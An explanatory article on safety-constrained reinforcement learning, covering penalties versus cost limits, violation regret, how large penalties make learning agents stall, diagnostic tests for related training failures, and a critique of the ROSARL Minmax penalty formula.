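# Large Penalties and Early Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning

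## What is being trained, and what counts as a violation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that scores best. Safety-constrained reinforcement learning deals with tasks where mistakes during this process can break equipment or hurt someone, such as controlling a robot, a car or a power grid. Its simplest tool is the penalty, a negative score for anything unsafe. A large penalty can disrupt training, even though it looks cautious, because the agent makes most of its mistakes at the start and so receives most of the punishment before it has any skill. The agent may then stall, settling on behaviour that avoids every penalty but never attempts the task, or it may keep breaking the safety rule while it learns. Distinguishing either failure from ordinary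 slow learning requires a precise definition of what the agent learns and what counts as breaking the rule.

### A robot on a beam

*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) gives the standard definitions, illustrated here with a robot that has to walk along a beam ten steps long, with a drop on both sides. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, including how far along the beam the robot is and how far it leans. The *actions* are the moves it can make, such as stepping forward, shifting its weight to one side, or standing still. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a single number, which in this example is +10 when the robot reaches the far end and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt, which lasts until the robot crosses, falls or runs out of time. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. (Many algorithms shrink later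 rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay, but the beam is short enough to ignore this.) A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state if the agent keeps following its current policy. Suppose the robot currently completes 30% of its crossings, and 60% of those in which it reaches the middle. The starting state then has a value of 3 and the middle a value of 6. A move from a state with a value of 3 to one with a value of 6 went better than expected, so the algorithm makes that move more likely. The algorithm estimates these values from past episodes, usually with a neural network called the *critic*, and the estimates can be poor for states the robot has rarely visited.

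*Exploration* means trying actions whose consequences the agent does not yet know. In the basic scheme that Achiam describes, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, with some randomness in its choices. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions that led to a high return and lowers it for those that led to a low return. The agent thus produces its own training data, and if no episode in the batch contains a reward, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce and the policy does not change. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of the actions they try. For example, a random lurch to the left is as likely when the robot already leans left as when it stands upright.

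### Penalty, limit or prohibition

So far the beam robot's only reason not to fall is that a fallen robot never collects its +10. An engineer who wants more caution can subtract a penalty, such as 100, for each fall. The agent still receives a single number that combines task performance and safety. Ray, Achiam and Amodei raise two objections in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, nobody can check before training whether a penalty of 100 corresponds to the level of safety the engineer intended. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even if a fixed penalty eventually produces a safe policy, it puts no bound on the falls during training.

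They propose to keep the danger out of the reward and record it as a separate *cost*, with a *limit* on how much of it a policy may incur. The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode under $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit, which a person chooses. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. If a fall has a cost of 1 and $d$ is 0.01, the engineer has asked for at most one fall per hundred crossings, a limit that can be understood before training starts. In other tasks, cost accumulates within an episode. Achiam's experiments on simulated robots use limits of 25, 50 or 200, depending on the task. Many algorithms enforce the limit with a multiplier, a weight on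 cost that they adjust during training.

Achiam favors a limit partly because, past some point, a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a penalty keeps trading task performance for ever smaller gains in safety. Critics of constrained methods reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward does. Ray and colleagues grant that this is a real concern, but conjecture that cost functions will at least carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. That may well be right, but they argue only that it is plausible, and their benchmark does not test it.

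Because the definition limits an expected value, the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random, a property that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Suppose the beam robot falls in 2% of crossings with a quick gait and never falls with a slow one. With a limit of 0.01, the best policy may be to toss a coin before each crossing and use the quick gait on heads, so that the robot falls in 1% of crossings on average.

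An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares a limit on expected damage with a limit on damage in every episode. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, after which it receives no more of either. When expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Damage then averages 5 per episode, but that probability implies that one episode in six has no damage, about a third have more than 5, and about 13% have more than 10. When damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Average damage and average reward are the same under both policies.

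A *chance constraint* falls between a limit on the average and an outright prohibition. It bounds the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to the limit on the average through an inequality: the probability of entering an unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A limit of 0.01 expected visits therefore guarantees a probability of at most 1%. A low probability doesn't guarantee a low expected number of visits, however. A policy that enters the unsafe region once in 200 episodes and stays there for 100 steps has a probability of only 0.5%, but an expected 0.5 visits per episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the two constraints as related but not equivalent. The inequality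 is no help with a limit of 25, because a probability never exceeds 1.

A prohibition is the strictest kind of constraint. In the notation of Wachi and colleagues, it requires the cost at every step to stay below a threshold with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies problems in which such rules apply from the first training episode, and names planetary exploration and healthcare as the applications that need them. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an agent in an unknown environment cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. Learning with no violations therefore requires prior knowledge, such as a model of the robot's balance or a policy that is already safe.

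### Safe at the end, or safe on the way

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning in problems where safety matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" is a source of confusion because it covers two different goals, a safe final policy and few violations during training. A method can achieve one without the other.

Suppose one method lets the beam robot fall 2,000 times in training and ends with a policy that falls once in a thousand crossings. Another allows 20 falls and ends with a policy that falls once in a hundred. If the training takes place in a simulator, the first method is better, because a simulated fall takes only a little computing time, the program puts the robot back at the start, and the fall may even supply useful data. On a physical robot, each fall could break a leg or damage a motor, and the project may run out of robots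 before it reaches the better policy. If a person is standing under the beam, even the second method's 20 falls are too many.

Ray and colleagues write that dangerous exploration is "usually not concerning" when all of it happens in a simulator. They expected this to change, because simulators of human beings are hard to build and agents that work with people may have to learn among them. García and Fernández describe an early case in which training became safer even though the scoring did not require it. A 2009 helicopter control competition scored entries on their performance after learning, with large negative rewards for crashes. The winner evolved a population of neural networks seeded with copies of teacher policies that flew without error, which sped up learning and indirectly reduced the damage during it.

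Researchers therefore need a measure of safety for the whole run. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, came with a standard way to compare algorithms by the final policy's task performance, its compliance with the limit, and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost over the entire training run. Ray and colleagues insist that a measure of safety in training should count everything the agent does during training, including exploratory actions, which separate test episodes leave out.

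### Violation regret, and the trouble with averages

Averaging cost over the whole run can hide violations. Suppose the limit is 25 and an algorithm alternates each episode between a policy with an expected cost of 0 and one with an expected cost of 50. Every second episode has an expected cost of twice the limit, but the average is 25, so the run appears to meet the limit and has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25 throughout.

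*Violation regret* removes the credit for the safe episodes. Over $K$ episodes, with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\}$$

A policy adds to the total only if its expected cost exceeds the limit, and the amount it adds is the excess. The alternating algorithm adds 25 every second episode and reaches 12,500 after a thousand, while the steady algorithm stays at zero. Without the "max", the sum for the alternating algorithm would also be zero, because each −25 offsets a +25. Efroni and colleagues drew attention to this "cancellation of errors" in 2020. They could bound the sum of positive excesses for algorithms that solve the CMDP by linear programming. For multiplier-based algorithms, which most practical systems use, they could bound only the weaker sum in which errors cancel, and they left the stronger result as an open question.

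Four years later, Müller and colleagues showed that the problem also occurs in practice. Algorithms with multipliers tend to swing back and forth around the best policy, so their average converges while the individual policies do not. The researchers generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They set the reward against the safety requirement, because the swings do not appear when a policy can meet the requirement without giving up reward. The standard algorithm kept violating the limit for as long as they ran it, yet it scored better than their corrected version on the measure that allows cancellation. A higher learning rate made the swings faster but did not change their size. The environment is too small to show much about how large the swings would be on a real robot, but the experiment does show that an algorithm can have a good average while it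 keeps violating the limit.

Their correction adds a term that favours more random policies and smaller multipliers, which damps the swings. They prove that violation regret then grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but the guarantee is weak, because halving the bound on that average takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. In their simulations, the algorithm did much better than the bound once they tuned its settings by hand. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a different algorithm to lower the growth rate to about $\sqrt{K}$, so halving the bound takes only four times as many episodes.

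A bound on violation regret also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total is 12,500, at most 500 episodes can have had an expected cost 25 or more above the limit, and the alternating run had exactly 500. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call violation regret a standard metric for violations in training, and note that it can rise rapidly early on, before the agent has learned to behave safely. This early period is the most important part of the curve to examine when a method is meant to protect hardware.

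Violation regret uses the *expected* cost of each policy, so it still misses variation among episodes of the same policy. The agent that goes left with probability 5/6 adds nothing to the regret, although a third of its episodes exceed 5. Expected cost also can't be observed directly. Using the cost of each single episode in the formula instead counts bad luck as a violation. Averaging over a window of recent episodes reduces the effect of luck, but if the policy changes within the window, high and low costs cancel out again. With a window of ten episodes, the alternating algorithm shows a flat line at 25 and a regret of zero. An unsmoothed plot of episode costs is a simple safeguard against this.

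The cost rate is also useful when every unit of cost is a separate harm, such as one collision or one broken part. The robot's owner pays for the total, so an episode with few harms offsets one with many. Violation regret suits cases where damage begins only above a threshold, as with heat in a motor or strain on a joint, because gentle use afterwards does not repair a snapped joint.

### What a clean record proves

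Suppose the trained beam robot crosses 300 times without a fall. If the probability of a fall is $p$ in every crossing, and crossings are independent, the chance of $n$ crossings in a row without a fall is $(1-p)^n$. A robot with a 1% chance of falling on each crossing would therefore complete 300 without a fall 4.9% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 clean crossings rule out fall rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

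The highest fall rate compatible with $n$ clean episodes at 95% confidence is close to $3/n$. To support a claim of less than one fall in a thousand crossings, the robot needs about 3,000 clean crossings. For one in ten thousand, it needs about 30,000, which would take a thousand hours at two minutes per crossing. A single fall among the 300 crossings raises the upper bound only from 1% to about 1.6%.

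The formula also assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. If the algorithm updates it after every ten episodes, 300 consecutive clean episodes cover thirty different policies, and the newest has run for only ten episodes. Ten clean episodes are compatible with a fall rate as high as 26%. The formula's assumption that episodes are independent can fail too. Three hundred crossings on one afternoon, on a dry beam in still air, may amount to the same conditions tested 300 times, and they provide little evidence about falls on a wet beam.

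How much this matters depends on which safety rule the engineer chose. 300 crossings without a violation can support a chance constraint of 1%, but are far too few to support one of 0.01%. No number of such crossings is enough for an outright prohibition, so the engineer has to argue from what they know about the robot and the beam.

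## How a large penalty stops exploration, and how to recognise it

The beam robot can only learn to cross by trying to cross, and it can stand still for free. Suppose a crossing earns it a reward $R$, a fall costs it a penalty $P$, and staying put earns 0. If the robot succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the average return of an attempt is $pR - (1-p)P$. That is better than standing still only if

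$$p > \frac{P}{P+R}$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even success rate*. With $R = 10$, it rises quickly with the penalty:

| Penalty for a fall | Break-even success rate | Average return of an attempt at 30% success | Average return of an attempt at 99.5% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | −4 | 9.90 |
| 100 | 0.909 | −67 | 9.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | −697 | 4.95 |

In the last column, the task is worth learning at all three penalties. But a robot that completes 30% of its crossings is in the third column, where standing still is better at all three. Setting the penalty at 100 in effect means that the robot should not cross with less than a 91% chance of success. That may be a sensible rule for the finished robot, but the learning algorithm applies it from the first episode, whatever the robot's skill is then.

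Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use the same calculation to check reward functions for self-driving cars. They call the break-even rate an indifference point, where driving and staying parked score equally. Of the nine published reward functions they could analyse this way, none required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. A heavier collision penalty might fix this, but they discuss the objection that the algorithm may then correctly learn that its current driving is too dangerous and get stuck on not moving. They note that whether a penalty discourages collisions or discourages driving depends on how well the current policy drives.

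### From a bad bet to no attempts

A crossing takes a long series of well-judged steps, while standing still takes no skill at all. The quickest way for the algorithm to raise the return is therefore to attempt fewer crossings. Let $a$ be the probability that the robot attempts one, and $m$ the average return of an attempt, here −67. The average return per episode is $am$. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises this average. If $a$ is a logistic function of an adjustable score $v$, and $p$ stays fixed for the moment, the slope they follow is

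$$\frac{d(am)}{dv} = a(1-a)\,m$$

The slope is about −17 when the robot attempts half of its crossings and about −0.7 when it attempts one in a hundred. Updates push the score down less strongly as attempts become rare in the data, but the push never reverses while $m$ is negative. Following this slope makes $a$ shrink roughly as $1/(|m|t)$, where $t$ is training time, and the average return approaches zero as $-1/t$. The robot could escape by getting better at crossing, but it practises only when it attempts a crossing, and the total number of attempts grows only with the logarithm of $t$. It therefore practises about as much between updates 10,000 and 100,000 as it did between 1,000 and 10,000.

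Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove a more general version for models that score +1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes the break-even rate $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Under their conditions, the average training reward rises towards zero at about the rate $1/t$ as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like progress. They also show why a common precaution, adding a small reward for keeping the policy random (an entropy bonus), fails. The bonus's gradient has the same factor $a(1-a)$, so it shrinks towards zero as attempts become rare, which is when the bonus is needed.

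Their collapse also requires different situations to share parameters, as in a neural network. Suppose the robot trains on a wide beam, which it crosses 95% of the time, and a narrow one, which it crosses 10% of the time. With a penalty of 100, an attempt earns 4.5 on average on the wide beam and −89 on the narrow one. A policy with a separate entry for each beam would keep crossing the wide one. A shared network may become less likely to step onto any beam, and the robot then gives up the wide beam too, even though crossing it was already worthwhile.

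Agents that learn the value of each action, instead of adjusting the policy directly, can get stuck in a similar way. If a run of early falls leaves the estimate for crossing too low, the agent avoids the beam and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high leads to more attempts, which correct it. Researchers who study human learning call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that it persists even when a bad impression reduces the number of later tries without ending them.

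All of this happens only if the robot has somewhere it can stay without being penalised. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes a version in which the car loses 1 on every step until it reaches the goal, whatever it does. The penalty gave the car something to learn from at every step, and exploration was no longer the bottleneck. The paper studies an exploration aid that sends the car back to the start at random moments, which did not help in this version.

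### Stalling at a penalty of less than 1%

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports stalling with a penalty of less than a hundredth of the reward for success. In its task, MysteryPath, an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path from a start square to a goal. The agent sees its own position and the goal. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start, and the path stays the same. Each episode lasts at most 128 steps and has a new path, so the agent has to find the way by trial and error and remember which steps were safe. In the basic version, it receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. In the penalty version, it also loses 1/128, about 0.008, for every step off the path. Even if every step in an episode were a fall, the agent would lose only 1 in total.

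The researchers used PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, to train six network architectures, five with memory and one without. They trained each with ten random seeds for 20 million steps. Without the penalty, the five architectures with memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of test episodes late in training, and the one without memory did so in 6%. With the penalty, the success rate was 0% for all six.

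Over the last 80% of training, the stalled runs had a median of zero falls per episode, so the agents would have looked flawless if judged only by falls. Their episodes ran to the full 128 steps. The critic's error was close to zero, since a return that is always zero is easy to predict. The policies remained highly random, but the agents moved only among squares they had already learned were safe. The researchers list the time of the first success for three runs each of two architectures. None of these six runs reached the goal, so the networks could not learn what it was worth.

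The break-even formula helps explain how such a small penalty could do this. If we ignore discounting and the time limit, each attempt ends either in a fall, with a reward of −1/128, or at the goal, with a reward of 1. The break-even success rate is therefore 1/129, or about 0.8%. An untrained agent guessing its way along an invisible path very probably succeeds less often than that.

An agent that cannot see the path has to fall now and then to find it, so Malegaonkar and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the falls as avoidable and the best policy as unchanged by the penalty. Even with the penalty, though, attempting the task was far better than standing still. One architecture, GatedDeltaNet, recovered with the help of an exploration bonus and eventually succeeded in 63% of episodes, with about seven falls in each. Seven falls reduced the reward by 0.05 in total,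 so its task reward was roughly 0.58 per episode, compared with 0 for the stalled version.

### What restored the attempts

The researchers tried two exploration bonuses. E3B pays the agent for observations unlike those it has already had in the same episode. NovelD pays when the agent moves to something less familiar from its training as a whole, and only on the first visit in an episode. In a separate experiment, they removed the penalty and paid the agent 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The table gives the success rates:

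| Architecture | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD | Progress reward, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

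Both bonuses ended the stall in all five architectures. In the runs with a listed first success, the agent first reached the goal within 10,000 steps. Later gains depended on the agent's memory. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did about as well as they had with a bonus and no penalty. GRU and LSTM, two older designs, only recovered to roughly their performance with neither a bonus nor a penalty. The memoryless network gained almost nothing because it could not remember the safe squares it found.

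Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the bonuses did not simply outweigh the penalty. E3B's average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty for a fall and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with both. But NovelD's bonus may well have outweighed the penalty over a whole episode, because the agent receives the bonus throughout and the penalty only when it falls. With NovelD, GatedDeltaNet fell 6.7 times per episode, for a total penalty of about 0.05, while an average bonus of 0.0023 per step adds up to as much as 0.29 over 128 steps.

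The falls came back along with the successes. With E3B, GRU fell 14 times per episode and reached the goal in only about a fifth of episodes, a success rate that would not justify so many falls on a real robot. The size of the bonus also matters. In a small check on the version without a penalty, with one run for each of two architectures, raising the bonus weight from 0.03 to 0.1 reduced success to zero.

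The progress reward worked better than either bonus for most of the memory architectures. Adding E3B to it made four of the five worse. RetNet, for example, dropped from 0.75 to 0.61. Adding NovelD did less harm and raised GatedDeltaNet to 0.82. The researchers did not combine the progress reward with the penalty, so the experiment does not show whether that reward would have prevented the stall.

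Another variant had no penalty and gave the agent a tiny reward, less than a thousandth of the reward at the goal, for stepping on squares it had already visited. Without a bonus, the memory architectures' success rates dropped to between 2% and 7%. A small reward for staying in familiar territory therefore lowered success nearly as much as a small penalty for leaving it. Either one makes staying in the safe area more attractive than an unskilled attempt at the goal.

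A penalty of similar size did not cause a collapse in MemoryS13, the study's memory task. The agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at a junction. Each move incurs a penalty of 1/845, and an episode lasts at most 845 steps. GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, with or without the penalty. GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but both drops were well within the spread between seeds.

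The researchers attribute the difference to this task having no penalty-free safe state, but in their appendix they describe a penalty-free action, which they call a sanctuary. The break-even calculation explains the difference better. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses earns 0.5 on average, so it would have to make more than 420 moves before the penalties for moving exceeded that reward. Attempting the task was therefore worthwhile from the beginning, and the agent had little incentive to choose the penalty-free action.

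A safe state where the agent can stay without penalty is therefore a risk to exploration mainly when the first attempts almost never succeed, and then a very small penalty for failure can be enough to stop it. The evidence for this is clear, but it comes from only two grid worlds and one learning algorithm, so it doesn't establish 1/128 as a threshold for other tasks.

### Other failures that look similar

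A run with a penalty in its reward can fail for reasons other than stalling, and a remedy for stalling may not fix them. The simplest check is to retrain in a simulator without the penalty. If the agent still never succeeds, the task is too hard for its exploration and the penalty is not the main problem. Logging how often the agent attempts the task separately from how often an attempt succeeds also helps, because a stalled agent stops trying while a slow learner keeps trying and gradually improves.

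Badly sized updates can also leave an agent's reward stuck near zero. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated auctions, where a bid below the winning level earns nothing and costs nothing. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with a critic, improved substantially, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there. One unlucky update can move nearly all bids below the winning level, and the agent then rarely gets feedback that would lead it to raise them again. The reward curve distinguishes this failure from stalled exploration, because these agents earned well before the drop and a stalled agent never does.

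Capping the size of each update kept a simpler policy-gradient method at high reward in every run. Some actor-critic runs still collapsed, and in one case the critic assigned higher values to losing bids than to winning ones. The cap is useful for distinguishing collapse from stalling because it does not cure stalling. When an agent stalls, the average update makes attempts less frequent, so smaller updates only delay the point at which attempts stop. A large penalty can cause both problems, since rare, heavy losses also make the updates noisier.

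An agent may also seek out accidents because they end the episode. If the beam robot lost 1 on every step of a 200-step episode, it would lose 200 by standing still, so jumping off at once for a penalty of 100 would give a higher return. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports that agents in one navigation task refused to enter a hallway they had to pass through when the collision penalty was too high. With too low a penalty, they collided on purpose to escape the negative reward that built up while they waited for others to pass.

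This failure looks different from stalling. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes and a lower success rate in tasks that could end in several ways. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes preliminary runs with a robot arm in which collisions ended the episode and one policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The researchers then let episodes continue after a collision. This change also works as a test for the failure, because the agent can no longer escape further negative rewards by colliding.

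Finally, accidents can return long after the agent seemed to have learned to avoid them. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent on a hill where it earned more reward the higher it stood, with a fatal drop beyond the top. The agent soon learned a nearly perfect policy, but then kept switching between it and a policy that always walked towards the drop. The accident rate levelled off, and further training did not reduce it. They attribute this to forgetting, since a safe policy produces no new accidents and the old ones fade from the training data.

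| Failure | Signs in the log | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Return rises from below zero to zero and stays there. Attempts and accidents vanish together. Episodes run to the time limit. The critic's error is near zero, and the policy may still look random. | Remove the penalty in a simulator. Attempts continue and some succeed. |
| Noisy updates | Return first climbs well above that of doing nothing, then drops suddenly, often at different times in different seeds. | Cap the size of each update. The drop disappears in at least some runs. |
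| Ending episodes early | Episodes get shorter while accidents become more frequent and success falls. | Let episodes continue after an accident, or make waiting free. Accidents become rarer. |
| Return of forgotten accidents | The agent performs well with few accidents, then repeats old ones at a rate that does not decline. | Save the states that preceded early accidents and track the value network's estimates for them. The estimates rise before the accidents return. |

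The test for forgetting follows from Lipton and colleagues' explanation, but they did not run it. Training more often on past accidents would be a less reliable test, because it did not improve on the standard algorithm in their comparison. Critic error alone is also a poor guide, because it can be low either when the critic has learned the task or when the agent has stopped doing anything.

When an agent settles on something other than the task, the reward itself may be wrong, in which case better exploration will not help. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a set of teaching exercises, shows how to check this by solving the task exactly. Its agent moves through a grid with a goal and several pits, and a student sets the reward for ending in a pit to +5. In all ten runs, the agent then ended every training episode in a pit. The agent had failed to explore, although it looked as if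 it was exploiting a badly written reward. The exact solution showed that walking to the goal was worth 6.38 from the start and ending in a pit only about 4. The pit became the better choice only when its reward was above about 7.8.

Few real tasks are small enough to solve exactly, but testing one competent policy can serve the same purpose. On the beam, an engineer could script a slow, careful crossing, run it a few hundred times in a simulator and score it with the same reward and penalty that the agent receives. If the script averages more than zero, a better policy than standing still exists and the agent has failed to find it. If it averages less than zero, the script is also below the break-even rate, and the engineer has to find a better script or reconsider the penalty before concluding that exploration is the problem.

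## Choosing the size of the penalty

A penalty can also be too small. Suppose that the slower of the beam robot's two gaits, which never falls, earns 8 per crossing instead of 10 because it takes longer. Without a penalty, the quick gait averages 9.8 despite falling in 2% of crossings, so the best policy is the unsafe one. A penalty $P$ for each fall lowers that average to $9.8 - 0.02P$, which is below 8 once $P$ exceeds 90. In general, a penalty makes the safer of two policies the better one if

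$$P > \frac{G_{\text{risky}} - G_{\text{safe}}}{f_{\text{risky}} - f_{\text{safe}}}$$

where $G$ is a policy's average return before penalties and $f$ is its probability of failure per episode. Here the risky gait earns 1.8 more and fails 0.02 more often, and 1.8/0.02 is 90.

A penalty of 91 is therefore enough, and it sets the break-even success rate of the quick gait at about 0.90. A penalty of 1,000 would not make the finished robot safer, because the slow gait already never falls, but it would raise the break-even rate to 0.99 and make stalling more likely. The best choice is a penalty just above the threshold, but an engineer rarely knows either of the two differences before training.

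### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two unknown differences with worst-case values. It covers undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends in a safe or an unsafe final state and all rewards lie between $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$. It defines a policy as safe if no other policy has a lower probability of failure from any state. Two properties of the environment then determine the penalty.

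The *diameter* $D$ is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The *controllability* $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, there is a state from which their probabilities of failure differ most, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. It is 1 in a deterministic environment, where a policy either always or never fails from a given state, and it approaches 0 as failure becomes entirely a matter of chance.

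A risky policy can earn at most about $(R_{\text{MAX}} - R_{\text{MIN}})D$ more than a safe one, and it fails at least $C$ more often from some state. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the Minmax penalty:

$$\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}} = \min\left\{R_{\text{MIN}},\; (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

The result is a reward for entering an unsafe state, so it is usually negative. Its absolute value is the size of the penalty.

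The formula can give a far larger penalty than the task needs, because it has to cover every reward function in the range. If the two gaits were the beam robot's only policies and the slow one took 20 steps, $D$ would be 20 and $C$ would be 0.02. With rewards between 0 and 10, the formula would then give a penalty of 10,000, although any penalty above 90 would be enough. The formula's penalty is so much larger because it allows for a policy that earns 10 at every step, while the robot can earn 10 only once.

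Nangue Tasse and colleagues also assume that a policy that never finishes an episode has an infinitely bad return, as it would if every step had a negative reward. Their formula compares safe and unsafe ways of finishing, so it does not apply to a robot that can stall by standing still without losing reward.

### A chain of four states

The researchers illustrate the formula with an agent that starts in state $s_0$ and has to reach a goal, $s_3$. One action leads to $s_2$, and the next move leads from there to the goal. The other action leads straight to an unsafe state, $s_1$. Each move costs 1. With probability $p$, the first action leads to $s_1$ instead, and each move from $s_2$ has the same probability of leaving the agent in $s_2$.

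When $p$ is 0, the safe route takes two moves and has a return of −2, while the unsafe route takes one and has a return of −1. The best policy therefore takes the unsafe route and fails. A penalty above 2 makes the safe route better. The formula also gives 2 as the threshold, since $R_{\text{MIN}}$ is −1, $R_{\text{MAX}}$ is 0, $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1.

Chance separates the two numbers. Comparing the average returns of the two actions shows that the safe route becomes the better one when the penalty exceeds $(2-p)/(1-p)$. For $p$ below 0.5, the formula gives $2/(1-2p)$:

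| Chance of a slip, $p$ | Controllability, $C$ | Penalty from the formula | Smallest penalty that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 100 | 2.96 |

As $p$ approaches 0.5, the agent's choice has less effect on where it ends up, so $C$ approaches 0 and the formula's penalty grows without limit. But the choice also has less effect on the task reward, which the formula ignores, and the penalty the agent needs never exceeds 3.

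Leaving controllability out is not a good way to reduce the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the diameter alone, and it was the worst of their options on the chain because, as the table shows, it stays at 2 for every $p$ below 0.5, which is slightly too small whenever a slip is possible.

### Sufficient, but not the smallest

The 2023 paper presents the formula as an exact boundary. According to its theorem, any reward below $\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}}$ in the unsafe states makes the optimal policy safe, and any reward above that value makes it unsafe whatever the task rewards are.

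The first half holds with two corrections. First, the range of rewards has to include zero. Suppose every move on the beam, including the last, has a reward of −1, and the robot can either walk ten steps to the end or jump off in one. $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are then both −1, and the formula gives a penalty of 1. Even with a penalty of 1.1, jumping off would be better than walking, which has a total reward of −10. If the range includes zero, the formula gives 10, the penalty at which jumping and walking are equally good. The chain example avoids this problem because it counts the zero reward that the agent receives after the end.

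The definition of controllability, $C$, also needs correcting so that its minimum leaves out pairs of equally safe policies. In a maze with two safe routes, the policies that follow them have the same probability of failure everywhere. Their difference is 0, so the current definition makes $C$ zero and the penalty infinite. The paper's value of 1 for deterministic tasks is right only with this change.

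The second half of the theorem is false. One counterexample is a task with a single state and two exits, a safe one worth 1 and an unsafe one worth 0. Every episode lasts one step, so $D$ is 1, and the agent fully controls the outcome, so $C$ is 1. The formula therefore puts the boundary at −1. But the optimal policy takes the safe exit whenever the unsafe one is worth less than 1, including at 0, which is above that boundary.

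The chain is also a counterexample, because the formula gives a penalty of 4 when $p$ is 0.25, but 3 is enough. The error is near the end of the proof, which takes a safe policy's probability of failure minus that of another policy and replaces this difference with $C$. The difference is zero or negative, because a safe policy fails no more often than any other, but $C$ is positive.

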